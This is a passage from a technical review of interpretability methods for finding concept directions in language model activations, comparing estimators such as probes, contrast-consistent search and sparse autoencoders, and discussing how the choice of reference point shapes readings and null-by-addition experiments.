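This needs pairs, but no labels for which half of each pair is hot. It also doesn't determine which end of v is hot, because replacing v with −v changes the sign inside each bracket and squaring removes that change. *Adaptive Kernel Selection for Kernelized Diffusion Maps* (2026) gives the standard remedy, which is to choose an anchor vector that isn't perpendicular to v and keep whichever of v and −v has a positive dot product with it. One pair with known labels can serve as the anchor. A researcher comparing layers needs to do this at every layer, or a direction may seem to reverse between layers when only its arbitrary sign has changed.

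Standard software subtracts the average from the data first, which can remove the feature. Suppose the differences, all hot minus cold, are (4, 1), (4, −1), (4, 1) and (4, −1). The formula above gives ±(1, 0), the temperature direction. Subtracting the average, (4, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the software returns ±(0, 1), the direction of the unwanted variation. Reversing the order within a random half of the pairs brings the average closer to zero and makes temperature the main source of variation again.

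The largest variation may also come from a feature other than the one being estimated. In the food example, the first principal component of the six activations is ±(0.62, 0.78), which is almost exactly food. Taking differences within the balanced pairs cancels food and gives ±(1, 0), so the result here depends on the matching. Wehner and colleagues report the same objection to principal components in general, that the direction with the highest variance need not be the one that leads from negative examples to positive ones.

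### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find out whether a language model represents a statement as true, without using human labels of what is true. Each input comes in two versions, such as a question followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No". Exactly one version is correct, but the method doesn't use that information. It trains a probe p to minimise

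[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is smallest when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is the confidence loss, which discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. For a probe without the constant b, consistency means θ · x⁺ = −θ · x⁻, so CCS makes opposition part of its objective by requiring the two versions to lie equally far from zero on opposite sides.

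The sign is again arbitrary. Replacing θ with −θ changes every probability p to 1 − p. A pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 becomes 0.1 and 0.9, and both losses stay the same. A probe for "true" and a probe for "false" therefore fit equally well, so the researcher needs at least one labelled example to tell them apart. CCS can also tilt like an ordinary probe. In the food example, the only directions that make the hot and cold readings of every pair exactly opposite are ±(0.8, −0.6).

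Schouten and Bloem tested CCS on nine datasets with Llama-2-7b, using 30 random initialisations. When they recorded activations at the answer word, accuracy was 99–100% on simple facts about cities, translations and number comparisons. On a dataset of logical inferences between sentences, it averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points between initialisations, and on two others it was not much better than guessing. They then removed each loss in turn. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 87% to 81% without the consistency loss and to 60% without the confidence loss.

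The confidence loss mattered more because it pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. A direction with no variation passes the consistency test trivially, because both readings are near zero. Schouten and Bloem therefore argue that the sum of the two readings should be small relative to the readings. This turns the search into an eigenproblem, which can be solved exactly and without random initialisation, though the sign of the direction remains arbitrary. At the full stop after a statement about cities, the two versions of their method were 99% accurate, compared with a median of 98% for CCS and 51% for the first principal component of the pair differences. At the answer word, all of these methods reached 99%.

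### Checking the readings when a statement is reversed

A probe with low CCS loss gives opposite readings for "Yes" and "No", but its readings may not reverse when the statement itself is reversed. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, test for this second reversal with Polarity-Aware CCS. They matched harmful statements with safe ones, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and added "Yes" and "No" to each. For each pair, the CCS probe gives four probabilities: s₊ and s₋ for the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and h₊ and h₋ for the harmful one.

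If the two statements are opposites, agreeing with one should read like disagreeing with the other, so s₊ should be close to h₋ and s₋ close to h₊. Polar Consistency measures how far they are from this:

PC = ½[(s₊ − h₋)² + (s₋ − h₊)²] × sign(s₊ − h₊) × sign(h₋ − s₋).

A small positive value is good. A negative value means that the preference for one statement reverses when the answer word changes. The Contradiction Index is large when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

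CI = s₊h₊ + s₋h₋.

Sadiekh and colleagues illustrate the metrics with four invented cases:

| Case | s₊ | s₋ | h₊ | h₋ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe statement reads as true | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Harmful statement reads as true | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradictory | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No clear polarity | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

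The first two cases score almost the same, so the metrics measure whether the readings oppose each other but not which statement the model favours. Neither metric is enough by itself, because the case with no clear polarity has the lowest Contradiction Index of the four, and a probe that outputs 0.5 for every input has a perfect Polar Consistency of 0 and a Contradiction Index of 0.5.

The experiments covered 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. One dataset had 622 pairs that mixed rephrasings with negations. Another had 625 pairs built only by adding or removing "not", which appeared about equally often in safe and harmful statements. A control dataset replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, the metrics differed little between the two real datasets, by 0.030 for Polar Consistency and 0.073 for the Contradiction Index. Replacing "not" with "ttt"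 changed them by 0.274 and 0.322. This is good evidence that the metrics depend on the negation and not just on an extra word.

The opposition was often weak, however. In the larger models, the probe separated safe from harmful statements at least 75% of the time in only 28% of layers, and the median Contradiction Index among those layers was 0.41. A symmetric probe with that score would give probabilities of about 0.71 and 0.29, far from the clean cases in the table. In the smaller models, only 1.6% of layers reached 75% accuracy.

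### Sparse autoencoders

The estimators above start from a feature that the researcher has chosen. An SAE learns a dictionary of directions first, and the researcher looks for the feature in it afterwards. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the usual form, in which an encoder computes the latents z from an activation x and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

z = activation function(xW_enc + b_enc)

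x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of nonzero latents. The training text needs no labels or pairs, but Wehner and colleagues note that SAEs need far more text than the other methods, partly because they learn many features at once.

Each latent has two directions: an encoder column that detects it and a decoder row that writes it. The encoder column's weights, like the tilted probe's, can also reflect other signals that it has to cancel out, so Jørgensen and Hansen recommend using the decoder row to represent the feature.

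An ordinary SAE doesn't identify a feature's opposite. Its activation function, usually ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so a "hot" latent can't become negative to represent cold. Cold text may activate a different latent, several latents or none that a person would call "cold". Subtracting the hot latent's decoder row from an activation moves the activation in a direction that the SAE never used during training to represent anything. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that there is no theory of how an SAE's latents should correspond to human concepts, and so no agreed criterion for when a latent has captured one.

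### Pairwise and one-sided training

The way a researcher sets up the comparison also affects whether an estimator gives one axis or two features. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compares two set-ups for features such as gender, emotion and language. Both change one target word in a sentence, for example from "she" to "he", and keep its context the same.

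Pairwise training uses natural examples of both classes and reverses the comparison between them. With oᵢ = 1 or −1 so that every difference points the same way, the direction is

d = (1/N) × sum of oᵢ(Fᵢ − Aᵢ),

where Fᵢ is the signal from the original word and Aᵢ the signal from its replacement. The result is one symmetric axis with a class at each end. One-sided training uses natural examples of only one class and contrasts them with anything that isn't in it. For two classes, it produces two separately learned features, one for the presence of each. For K classes there are K one-sided features but K(K − 1)/2 pairwise ones, which for ten classes is 10 and 45.

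As with the love − hate vector, this result isn't evidence of whether the network has one feature or two. For gender, the one-sided "she" feature is the average of "she" minus "he" over sentences that originally contained "she", and the "he" feature is the average of "he" minus "she" over sentences that originally contained "he". If the context made no difference, the two would be exactly opposite, even in a network that stored "she" and "he" as unrelated features. One-sided training is most useful for features with no natural opposite, where the replacement only represents the feature's absence. The two set-ups performed mostly similarly on tasks that allowed both.

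Drechsel and Herbold also compared activations with gradients, which measure how a small change to the activations or to the model's weights would affect the probability of the target word. Across 15 tasks and ten models, averaging activations was best at detecting features, while averaging gradients was better at changing the model's next word. Gradients with respect to the weights had the largest effect overall, and gradients with respect to activations had roughly twice the effect of the activations themselves. Timing may explain part of this advantage, because the activations for "she" and "he" differ only once the word is in the text, but an intervention has to act before the model produces it.

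### How the estimators compare

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison. It took 500 concepts from a list of SAE labels, generated 144 training examples for each, and tested every method at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated whether the output contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, and *AxBench* combined the three ratings into a score from 0 to 2.

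| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| First principal component of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| First principal component of texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| SAE latent chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
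| ReFT-r1, trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference of means and the probe were equally good at detection, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. Tilted probes would produce this pattern, although Wu and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Detection was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. The principal components were at a disadvantage because the pairs were random, and many would have contained two texts with the same label. Matched pairs would remove this problem. Since the contrast was between texts with and without a concept, none of these scores measure how well a method finds an opposite.

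Jørgensen and Hansen revisited the SAE result in May 2026. They labelled latents by matching them with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a steering strength for each latent. On Gemma-2-9B, SAEs then steered nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that had scored about 0.6 in AxBench. They steered worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen evaluated only the best matches between latents and tags, while AxBench had set the concepts in advance. Their result shows that SAEs contain many latents that steer well, but it doesn't show that a researcher will find one for a given concept.

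*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports newer AxBench results across three models. Steering with principal components raised the average score by 193% over the unsteered model, and the paper's own method, which uses several directions per concept, raised it by 404%. These gains were measured with no minimum for output quality. With a minimum rating of 1.4 for fluency and following instructions, the gain from principal components fell to 96%.

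*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to concepts with many values, such as animals and countries. It compared single directions with subspaces, which combine several directions. Most of the subspaces also had an offset equal to the average activation for the concept. On Gemma-3-1B, a single difference of means had an AxBench score of 0.41, while a subspace built from differences between the means of many values scored 1.22. Subspaces built in the same format from principal components and probes scored 1.21 and 1.12, so the choice of estimator mattered much less than in the original benchmark. Removing the offset lowered the scores considerably. Sampling in random directions around the average scored 0.84, about twice the score of the single direction, but it did much worse on the other three models.

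### Choosing an estimator

For a null by addition, it makes sense to use two estimates: a probe to read the feature, and the difference of means from matched pairs to change it. In the balanced food example, subtracting one unit of w brings the probe's reading of the hot sentence to zero without adding any food. Other situations call for other methods:

| Situation | Suitable estimator | Main risk |
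|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs with known poles | Difference of means | It includes anything that differs in the same way across the pairs |
| Labelled examples, and only a reading is needed | Linear probe | Adding its weights to activations may change other features |
| Pairs with unknown poles | The eigenproblem version of CCS, with one labelled pair to set the sign | It may find a different feature that also reverses within pairs |
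| No concept chosen in advance | SAE | The opposite may have its own latent, or none |
| A feature with no natural opposite | One-sided difference of means | The negative end means absence at most |
| The strongest possible effect on the next word | Average of gradients with respect to the model's weights | It edits the weights rather than the activations, and is worse at detecting the feature |
| A concept with many values | Subspace with an offset | No single direction is its opposite |

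## Deciding where zero lies

A direction lets a researcher compute a temperature reading for any activation, but it doesn't determine which reading means neither hot nor cold. In the running example, the dot product with w is 6.2 for the hot sentence and 2.2 for the cold one. These became 3 and −1 only because the example included a reference point, m. A trained network has no labeled reference point, so the researcher has to choose one. That choice can determine whether cold counts as the opposite of hot or just as less heat.

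### What training leaves open

Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its outputs, and many settings of the weights give the same outputs. Suppose one layer produces an activation h and the next computes Wh + b from it. A different first layer could produce Ah + c instead, where A is any invertible matrix and c is any vector. If the next layer then uses the weights WA⁻¹ and the constant b − WA⁻¹c, it computes exactly what it did before. Unless someone fixes a concept's direction during training, this leaves four things open:

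| Freedom | Change | Effect on the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Add the same vector to every activation | Adding (10, 10, 10) raises the cosine similarity of hot and cold from 0.88 to 0.99 |
| Sign | Reverse the direction | Hot reads −3 and cold reads 1 |
| Scale | Multiply every activation by the same positive number | Doubling gives readings of 6 and −2 |
| Axes | Rotate the space or stretch it unevenly | Doubling only the first coordinate raises the cosine similarity to 0.96 |

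Real transformers have less freedom than this. Most rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer uses it. Later weights can still absorb a rotation or a uniform rescaling, but generally not a shift or an uneven stretch. Raw zero matters to the computation because this rescaling measures each activation's size from it, but that doesn't make it neutral in temperature.

The freedom also depends on where in the model the researcher looks. In attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, the model compares vectors called queries and keys by their dot products. Yao and colleagues point out that a matching change to the keys can cancel any invertible change to the queries. The angle between two keys can therefore change while the model's outputs stay the same. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it doesn't alter the angles there.

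Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in the particular set of weights training produced are facts about that model. But they argue that such a fact should be attributed only to that training run until someone shows that it recurs in others.

Steering coefficients are hard to compare across experiments because their meaning depends on scale. Turner and colleagues left their difference vectors at their original lengths, while Panickssery and colleagues gave the vectors for different behaviours a common length within each layer, so a coefficient of 5 means different things in the two papers. It can also mean different things at two layers of one model, because residual stream activations get longer as later layers add to them.

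### The same predictions from different word vectors

At the output layer, a language model compares the final activation, λ, with a vector γ for each word in its vocabulary (strictly, each token). The probability of word y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). Adding a constant vector c to every word vector gives

exp(λ · (γ(y) + c)) = exp(λ · c) × exp(λ · γ(y)).

The factor exp(λ · c) is the same for every word, so it disappears when the model divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to one. A change of axes also cancels if the two sides change together. If every word vector becomes Aγ(y) and the final activation becomes A⁻ᵀλ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse, then

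(A⁻ᵀλ) · (Aγ(y)) = λ · γ(y).

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two changes by subtracting a constant from the word vectors before applying A.

A two-word vocabulary is enough to show the consequences. Let λ = (1, 2), and let the word vectors be (2, 0) for "hot" and (−1, 1) for "cold". The dot products with λ are 2 and 1, which give "hot" a probability of 0.73, and the cosine similarity of the two word vectors is −0.71. Adding (3, 1) to both vectors gives (5, 1) and (2, 2). The dot products become 7 and 6, so the probability is still 0.73, but the cosine similarity is now 0.83. "Hot" and "cold" can therefore point in nearly opposite directions or in similar ones without any change in the model's predictions. The difference between the two word vectors is (3, −1) in both cases.

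Only the word vectors have this free constant. Adding c to the activation λ would change the probabilities, because it would add c · γ(y) to each word's score, and that amount differs from word to word.

Some properties don't depend on which version training reaches. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a 2024 theorem about models that give the same output probabilities. Under certain conditions, each linear property the theorem covers holds in all of these models or in none.

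### Choosing axes with the causal inner product

If many sets of axes give the same predictions, a researcher needs another rule to decide which features are perpendicular. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) base this rule on which concepts can vary independently. They represent a concept by pairs of output words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. For example, gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of male or female with English or French.

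An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and the ordinary dot product is one example. A causal inner product is one that gives zero for any two causally separable concepts. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, restate the concrete version that Park and colleagues use:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

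where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the word vectors have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them. The vectors u = (2, 1) and v = (2, −1) have an ordinary dot product of 3 and a cosine similarity of 0.6. Their causal inner product is (2 × 2)/4 − (1 × 1)/1 = 0, so this rule makes them perpendicular. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an equivalent procedure called whitening, which multiplies the word vectors by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) and then uses ordinary dot products.

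The result is the same for any equivalent set of word vectors. Applying A to every word vector changes the covariance in a way that cancels A, and adding a constant to all of them leaves the covariance unchanged. The rule also relates the vector used to read a concept to the vector used to change it, since the two coincide after whitening. But it only determines lengths and angles, not which end of a direction is positive or which activation is neutral in temperature.

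Other researchers have questioned how much this geometry reveals about concepts. Nguyen and Leng object that single-word pairs can't capture a concept like truthfulness, because no one word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. The pairs are also ambiguous, because "king" and "queen" differ in first letter and playing-card rank as well as gender. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that the perpendicular directions Park and colleagues report occur practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a small inner product is weak evidence that two concepts are independent.

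Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the causal geometry helps map a concept's direction from one language to another. Across 17 models and four pairs of languages, whitening before aligning the two spaces beat ordinary alignment 50.3% of the time. When they kept the covariance's variances but replaced its axes with random ones, the figure was 51.0%. The covariance's own axes therefore didn't help on this task, though the experiment didn't test whether they make separable concepts perpendicular.

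Park and colleagues later extended their framework to features with no natural contrast, such as whether the output is about an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* represents these features as vectors, with a length as well as a direction. Length is measured from the origin, so the choice of origin matters for these features too.

### Measuring against chosen examples

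Another approach is to describe an activation by its similarity to chosen examples, which doesn't require choosing any axes. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, call these examples anchors. An activation h becomes the list

(cos(h, a₁), cos(h, a₂), …, cos(h, aₖ)),

where each a is the same network's activation for one anchor. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the whole space leaves the list unchanged.

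Moschella and colleagues tested this on two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, trained separately on different text. They compared about 20,000 shared words, using 300 random words as anchors. The average cosine similarity between a word's two original vectors was 0.01, but between its two lists of similarities to the anchors it was 0.86. When words were matched by these lists, the closest match in the other set was usually the same word. The words therefore had much the same arrangement in both sets, although the axes were unrelated.

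But anchors don't remove the need for an origin. A cosine measures the angle between two vectors as seen from zero, so shifting every activation changes the list. Moschella and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the normalisation inside networks to keep activations centred. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, replace the cosine with

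(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where μ and Σ are the average and covariance of the activations. This has the same form as the causal inner product, but it uses the spread of the activations and subtracts their average first. With the original method, a sentiment classifier trained on German reviews scored 67% on French ones from a different model. With the new method it scored 92%. Svendsen and colleagues also replaced the random anchors with learned ones, so the improvement can't all be credited to the change of origin.

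### Readings with and without a constant

A linear reading is a dot product with nothing added, so it is always zero at raw zero. An affine reading adds a constant, which moves its zero elsewhere. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that much work on linear representations doesn't specify which kind it means. For a direction w of length one and a reference point m, the two readings are

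linear: w · h

affine: w · (h − m) = w · h − w · m.

They argue against treating raw zero as the default because typical activations are far from it and the typical level of most behaviours in a network isn't "none".

In the formula, the reference m affects a temperature reading only through w · m, which is 3.2 in the running example. The points (4, 1, 0) and (0, 4, 0) both have a dot product of 3.2 with w, so using either as the reference gives every sentence the same temperature reading, but the residues differ. A researcher can therefore null temperature knowing only w · m, but needs a full reference activation to interpret what remains.

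The constant also corrects projection. Projecting out w moves both sentences' activations to (2.08, −1.56, 2), which is colder than the cold sentence's original activation. Adding 3.2w back gives (4, 1, 2), or m + t, the same activation that null by addition produced.

Choosing a different reference can also give a different opposite. One way to build the opposite of an activation is to reflect it, by keeping everything else and reversing its reading. The hot sentence's reflection depends on where zero lies:

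| Point of reflection | Hot reading before and after | Result measured from m |
|---|---|---|
| Raw zero | 6.2 → −6.2 | −9.4 |
| m | 3 → −3 | −3 |
| Midpoint of hot and cold | 2 → −2 | −1 |

The actual cold sentence lies at −1 relative to m. Reflection through the midpoint reproduces this value exactly because the cold sentence was used to compute the midpoint. Reflection through raw zero gives a value far colder than any sentence in the example.

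Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, treat both operations more generally. They consider every map that changes an activation h into Ah + b, and look for the one that disturbs activations least while removing or reversing their linear relationship with a concept. In each solution, b = μ − Aμ, where μ is the average activation, so the map is

h → μ + A(h − μ).

The average activation is the origin. Gaintseva and colleagues show that plain projection and reflection are the best maps of their kind when the data have mean zero and variance one in every direction. Raw activations usually don't meet these conditions.

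They tested this by turning horses into motorcycles in SDXL, an image generator. Plain reflection and the version corrected for the average and covariance did this about equally well. But plain reflection altered pictures of cows more, scoring 42.7 compared with 25.2 on FID, which measures the difference between two sets of images. The corrected version also did better on pigs and dogs, but slightly worse on legislators. Because it makes both corrections at once, these results don't isolate the effect of the origin.

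Both reflections also turned requested motorcycles into horses, because a reflection swaps the two sides. Gaintseva and colleagues' own method, which maps one concept to another but not back, left the motorcycles almost unchanged.

### How much cold cancels hot

The reference also determines how much of one pole cancels the other. Take a weighted average of the two sentences' activations, with a share p of hot and 1 − p of cold. Using a weighted average rather than a sum means that the mixture contains the reference point only once. If the readings are r_hot and r_cold, the mixture reads

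p × r_hot + (1 − p) × r_cold,

which is zero when

p = −r_cold / (r_hot − r_cold).

The denominator is 4 whatever the reference, because moving zero shifts both readings equally. The numerator depends entirely on the reference. Measured from m, the readings are 3 and −1, so p = 1/4 and the null takes one part hot to three parts cold:

(hot + 3 × cold) / 4 = (4, 1, 2) = m + t.

The readings are 2 and −2 when measured from the midpoint of the pair, (4.6, 1.8, 2), so equal parts of the two sentences cancel. If we measure from raw zero instead, the readings are 6.2 and 2.2. The formula then gives p = −0.55, which isn't a possible share, so no mixture of the two sentences cancels temperature.

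Reversing the direction turns readings of 3 and −1 into −3 and 1, and doubling the scale turns them into 6 and −2, but both pairs still cancel at a mixing ratio of one to three. Changing the axes also leaves the ratio the same if the researcher adjusts the reading vector to match. Of the four freedoms, only the choice of origin changes the mixing ratio.

The table compares five possible references. In the second row's dataset, 70% of the sentences are as hot as the example's hot ones and 30% are as cold as its cold ones. The sentences cover many topics, whose contributions average to zero. The last column gives the angle between hot and cold after subtracting the reference from both.

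| Reference | Hot | Cold | Mixture that cancels | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw zero | 6.2 | 2.2 | None | 0.88 |
| Dataset average | 1.2 | −2.8 | 7 parts hot to 3 parts cold | 0.08 |
| Midpoint of the pair | 2 | −2 | Equal parts | −1 |
| Neutral text on many topics (m) | 3 | −1 | 1 part hot to 3 parts cold | 0.12 |
| Neutral text on the same topic (m + t) | 3 | −1 | 1 part hot to 3 parts cold | −1 |

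After m is subtracted, hot and cold still have a cosine similarity of 0.12 because both sentences contain the topic t. The topic contributes 4 to their dot product, and temperature contributes −3. Subtracting the activation for neutral text on the same topic removes t and leaves 3w and −w, which point in opposite directions.

Using the midpoint as zero also gives a cosine similarity of −1, but it would do so for any two different activations, even those for a hot sentence and a sentence about tax law. Two hot sentences with strengths of 10 and 6 become 2 and −2 when measured from their midpoint, although neither is cold. The midpoint is useful for placing a boundary between two groups, but it can't provide evidence that they are opposites. Neutral text on the same topic can provide that evidence because using it as zero doesn't guarantee a similarity of −1. Strengths of 10 and 6 would both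 be positive when measured from neutral text, giving a cosine similarity of 1.

### Subtracting the average

Many researchers use the average activation of a large dataset as their reference, which is called mean-centring. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, estimate a feature's vector by averaging the activations of texts with the feature and subtracting the average over a sample of the training data, which removes the offset common to all activations:

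f ≈ μ_target − μ_training.

They tested this on GPT-J with vectors for simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital. Adding the average activation from worked examples of a task can make the model perform that task on a new input. At layer 15, average accuracy over six tasks was 29.2% without mean-centring and 45.7% with it. Most of the gain came from two tasks, giving capitals and translating English into French, and centring didn't help at every layer. The size of a layer's offset didn't seem to predict how much centring helped there.

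Acharya and colleagues' linear probes may have failed on one model because the activations weren't centred. They trained the probes on uncentred activations for 27 concepts. On two models, the probes averaged over 99% accuracy, but on Gemma-2-9B they reached 50%, no better than guessing, for 25 of the concepts. They suspect that the uncentred inputs interacted with the model's normalisation, but didn't test this by centring the inputs.

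The dataset average removes the common offset well but is a poor definition of neutral. In the table, the average has a temperature of 1.8 relative to m because most of the dataset's sentences are hot. Measured from the average, a lukewarm sentence would have a temperature of −1.8, which is colder than the cold sentence measured from m. The null at seven parts hot to three parts cold only reflects the dataset's proportions. Removing temperature around this average would also leave every sentence somewhat warm.

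Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues show that moving the average can change a result even when the data stay the same. They use conceptors, filters that keep the directions in which a set of activations varies most and shrink the rest. Each filter acts on h − c, where c is a reference the researcher chooses. They fitted one filter to positive reviews, one to negative reviews and one to a mixture, using the same number of texts for each. They then measured how much of the positive–negative difference in a new type of review lay within each filter's 20 strongest directions.

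| Fitted to (Gemma-2-2B) | Centred on the fitted texts' own average | Centred on a shared average |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 52.3% | 78.1% |
| Negative reviews | 48.4% | 80.2% |
| Both | 75.5% | 75.4% |

Fitting to both poles looks much better than fitting to either one when each pole's own average is subtracted, but slightly worse when a shared average is subtracted. Subtracting the positive reviews' own average removes what distinguishes them as a group from negative reviews, while subtracting a shared average preserves it. Across five models and three concepts, fitting to both poles beat the positive-only filter in all 15 cases with separate averages, but in only four with a shared one.

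### Different kinds of neutral text

Neutral text comes closest to the ordinary meaning of zero, but there is more than one kind. A sentence can leave temperature out ("The soup came in a bowl") or place it in the middle ("The soup was lukewarm"). Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote both kinds for sentiment. Some of their sentences are descriptive, such as one about watching a film in the evening, and others are attitudinal, about having no strong feelings. For political stance, the descriptive sentences say that people are discussing proposals on an issue, and the attitudinal ones say that the speaker is undecided.

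For sentiment, directions carried over to new topics much better with attitudinal neutral sentences than with descriptive ones in four of the five models. For political stance, the two kinds scored almost the same:

| Partner for a left-leaning sentence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 14.4% | 33.0% | 8.5% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
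| Descriptive neutral | 62.3% | 58.6% | 57.3% | 65.1% | 59.5% |
| Undecided | 58.2% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 63.8% | 58.8% |

So attitudinal neutral text doesn't always give a more consistent direction. Repeated phrasing may explain the different results. In the published examples, both kinds of neutral political sentence use general phrases that would fit any issue, whereas the descriptive film sentence mentions a specific detail.

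These scores measure how consistently a partner gives the same direction across topics, not where zero lies along it. To find zero, a researcher could fix one direction, computed as positive minus negative, and average the readings of each kind of neutral sentence along it. If the two averages are close together and lie between the poles, they support a common zero. If they are far apart, the feature has no single neutral point for that model and layer, and the mixing ratio depends on which kind of neutral the researcher means.

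What counts as a neutral temperature also depends on the topic. Bath water at 40°C is pleasantly warm, but a day at 40°C is very hot. If the network represents temperature relative to expectations, its neutral point will be at a different temperature for baths than for weather. Neutral sentences on the same topic as the pair account for this better than an average over all topics.

### Making the reference visible

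Yao and colleagues recommend that a study specify the kind of object it measures, how it obtained that object, what it claims about it, and where in the model it took the activations. They also recommend checking the whole analysis, because one step that depends on the choice of axes makes the conclusion depend on it too. For a null measurement, this means reporting:

- the layer and token position
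- the texts behind the reference, and how the researcher averaged them
- the plain dot products of both poles and of the reference
- the readings measured from the reference, and the mixing ratio
- the readings from at least one other plausible reference

A report on the running example could read: "At layer 16, at the final full stop, the dot products with the temperature direction were 6.2 for hot, 2.2 for cold and 3.2 for lukewarm sentences on the same topic. With the lukewarm value as zero, hot was 3 and cold was −1, so a mix of one part hot to three parts cold gave zero."

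Reporting the plain dot products lets a reader choose a different zero without repeating the experiment. Hot and cold lie on opposite sides of any reference whose dot product is between 2.2 and 6.2. The lukewarm sentences, at 3.2, are only 1 above the lower limit. If sentences that don't mention temperature had a dot product of 2.0, hot and cold would both be positive relative to them, and the claim that cold is the opposite of hot would hold only relative to the lukewarm sentences.

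## Cancelling a feature with a candidate opposite

Once a researcher has a temperature direction and a neutral reference point, null by addition can test what opposes "hot" in the network. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the reading: the layer, the token position, the direction and the reference activation.
2. Choose several candidate opposites, including some that ought to fail. For "hot", these could be cold, snow, wetness and a random direction.
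3. Mix each candidate with the hot activation in increasing amounts.
4. Note the amount at which the temperature reading returns to zero.
5. Subtract the reference activation from the mixture at that point to get the residue.
6. Apply the same amounts to inputs that played no part in the earlier steps.

Mixing can mean averaging activations, as in the mixture of one part hot to three parts cold, or adding a multiple of a vector c to the hot activation. If the hot reading is r, adding a times c changes it to r + a(w · c), which is zero when a = −r/(w · c). The vector c must be a difference between two activations, such as cold minus neutral, because a whole activation also contains the reference point. Adding the cold sentence's whole activation to the hot one would raise the temperature reading from 3 to 5.2.

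The researcher can instead combine the inputs, for example by superimposing two images or by writing a paragraph with one hot sentence and three cold ones. The network then determines how they mix, and no formula gives the amount needed to cancel the feature in advance, so the researcher has to search for it. Chichilnisky and Wandell (1999) used a similar search with human observers in *Trichromatic opponent color classification*. They mixed a plainly reddish colour with a plainly greenish one, adjusted the proportions after each answer, fitted a curve to the share of "reddish" answers, and took the point where it crossed 50% as the balance.

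Published experiments contain most of the six steps, but don't combine them into a single protocol for language models. Fixing a reading, adding an opponent, stopping at a reference value and looking at what remains all come from hue cancellation. Adding vectors comes from work on steering. Three other parts are inferred from the ways these experiments can go wrong: including candidates that should fail, comparing their residues in activation space, and reusing the amounts on new inputs.

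The last step matters because an amount that works on one set of inputs may not work on another. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which the effects of steering varied greatly between behaviours and were sometimes the opposite of what the researchers wanted. An average can hide such variation. Suppose three new hot sentences have readings of 2, 3 and 4, and the researcher mixes each with three parts of a cold sentence at −1. The mixtures read −0.25, 0 and 0.25. Their average is zero, but only one of the three is balanced, so the researcher should report the spread as well.

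### What the mixture leaves behind

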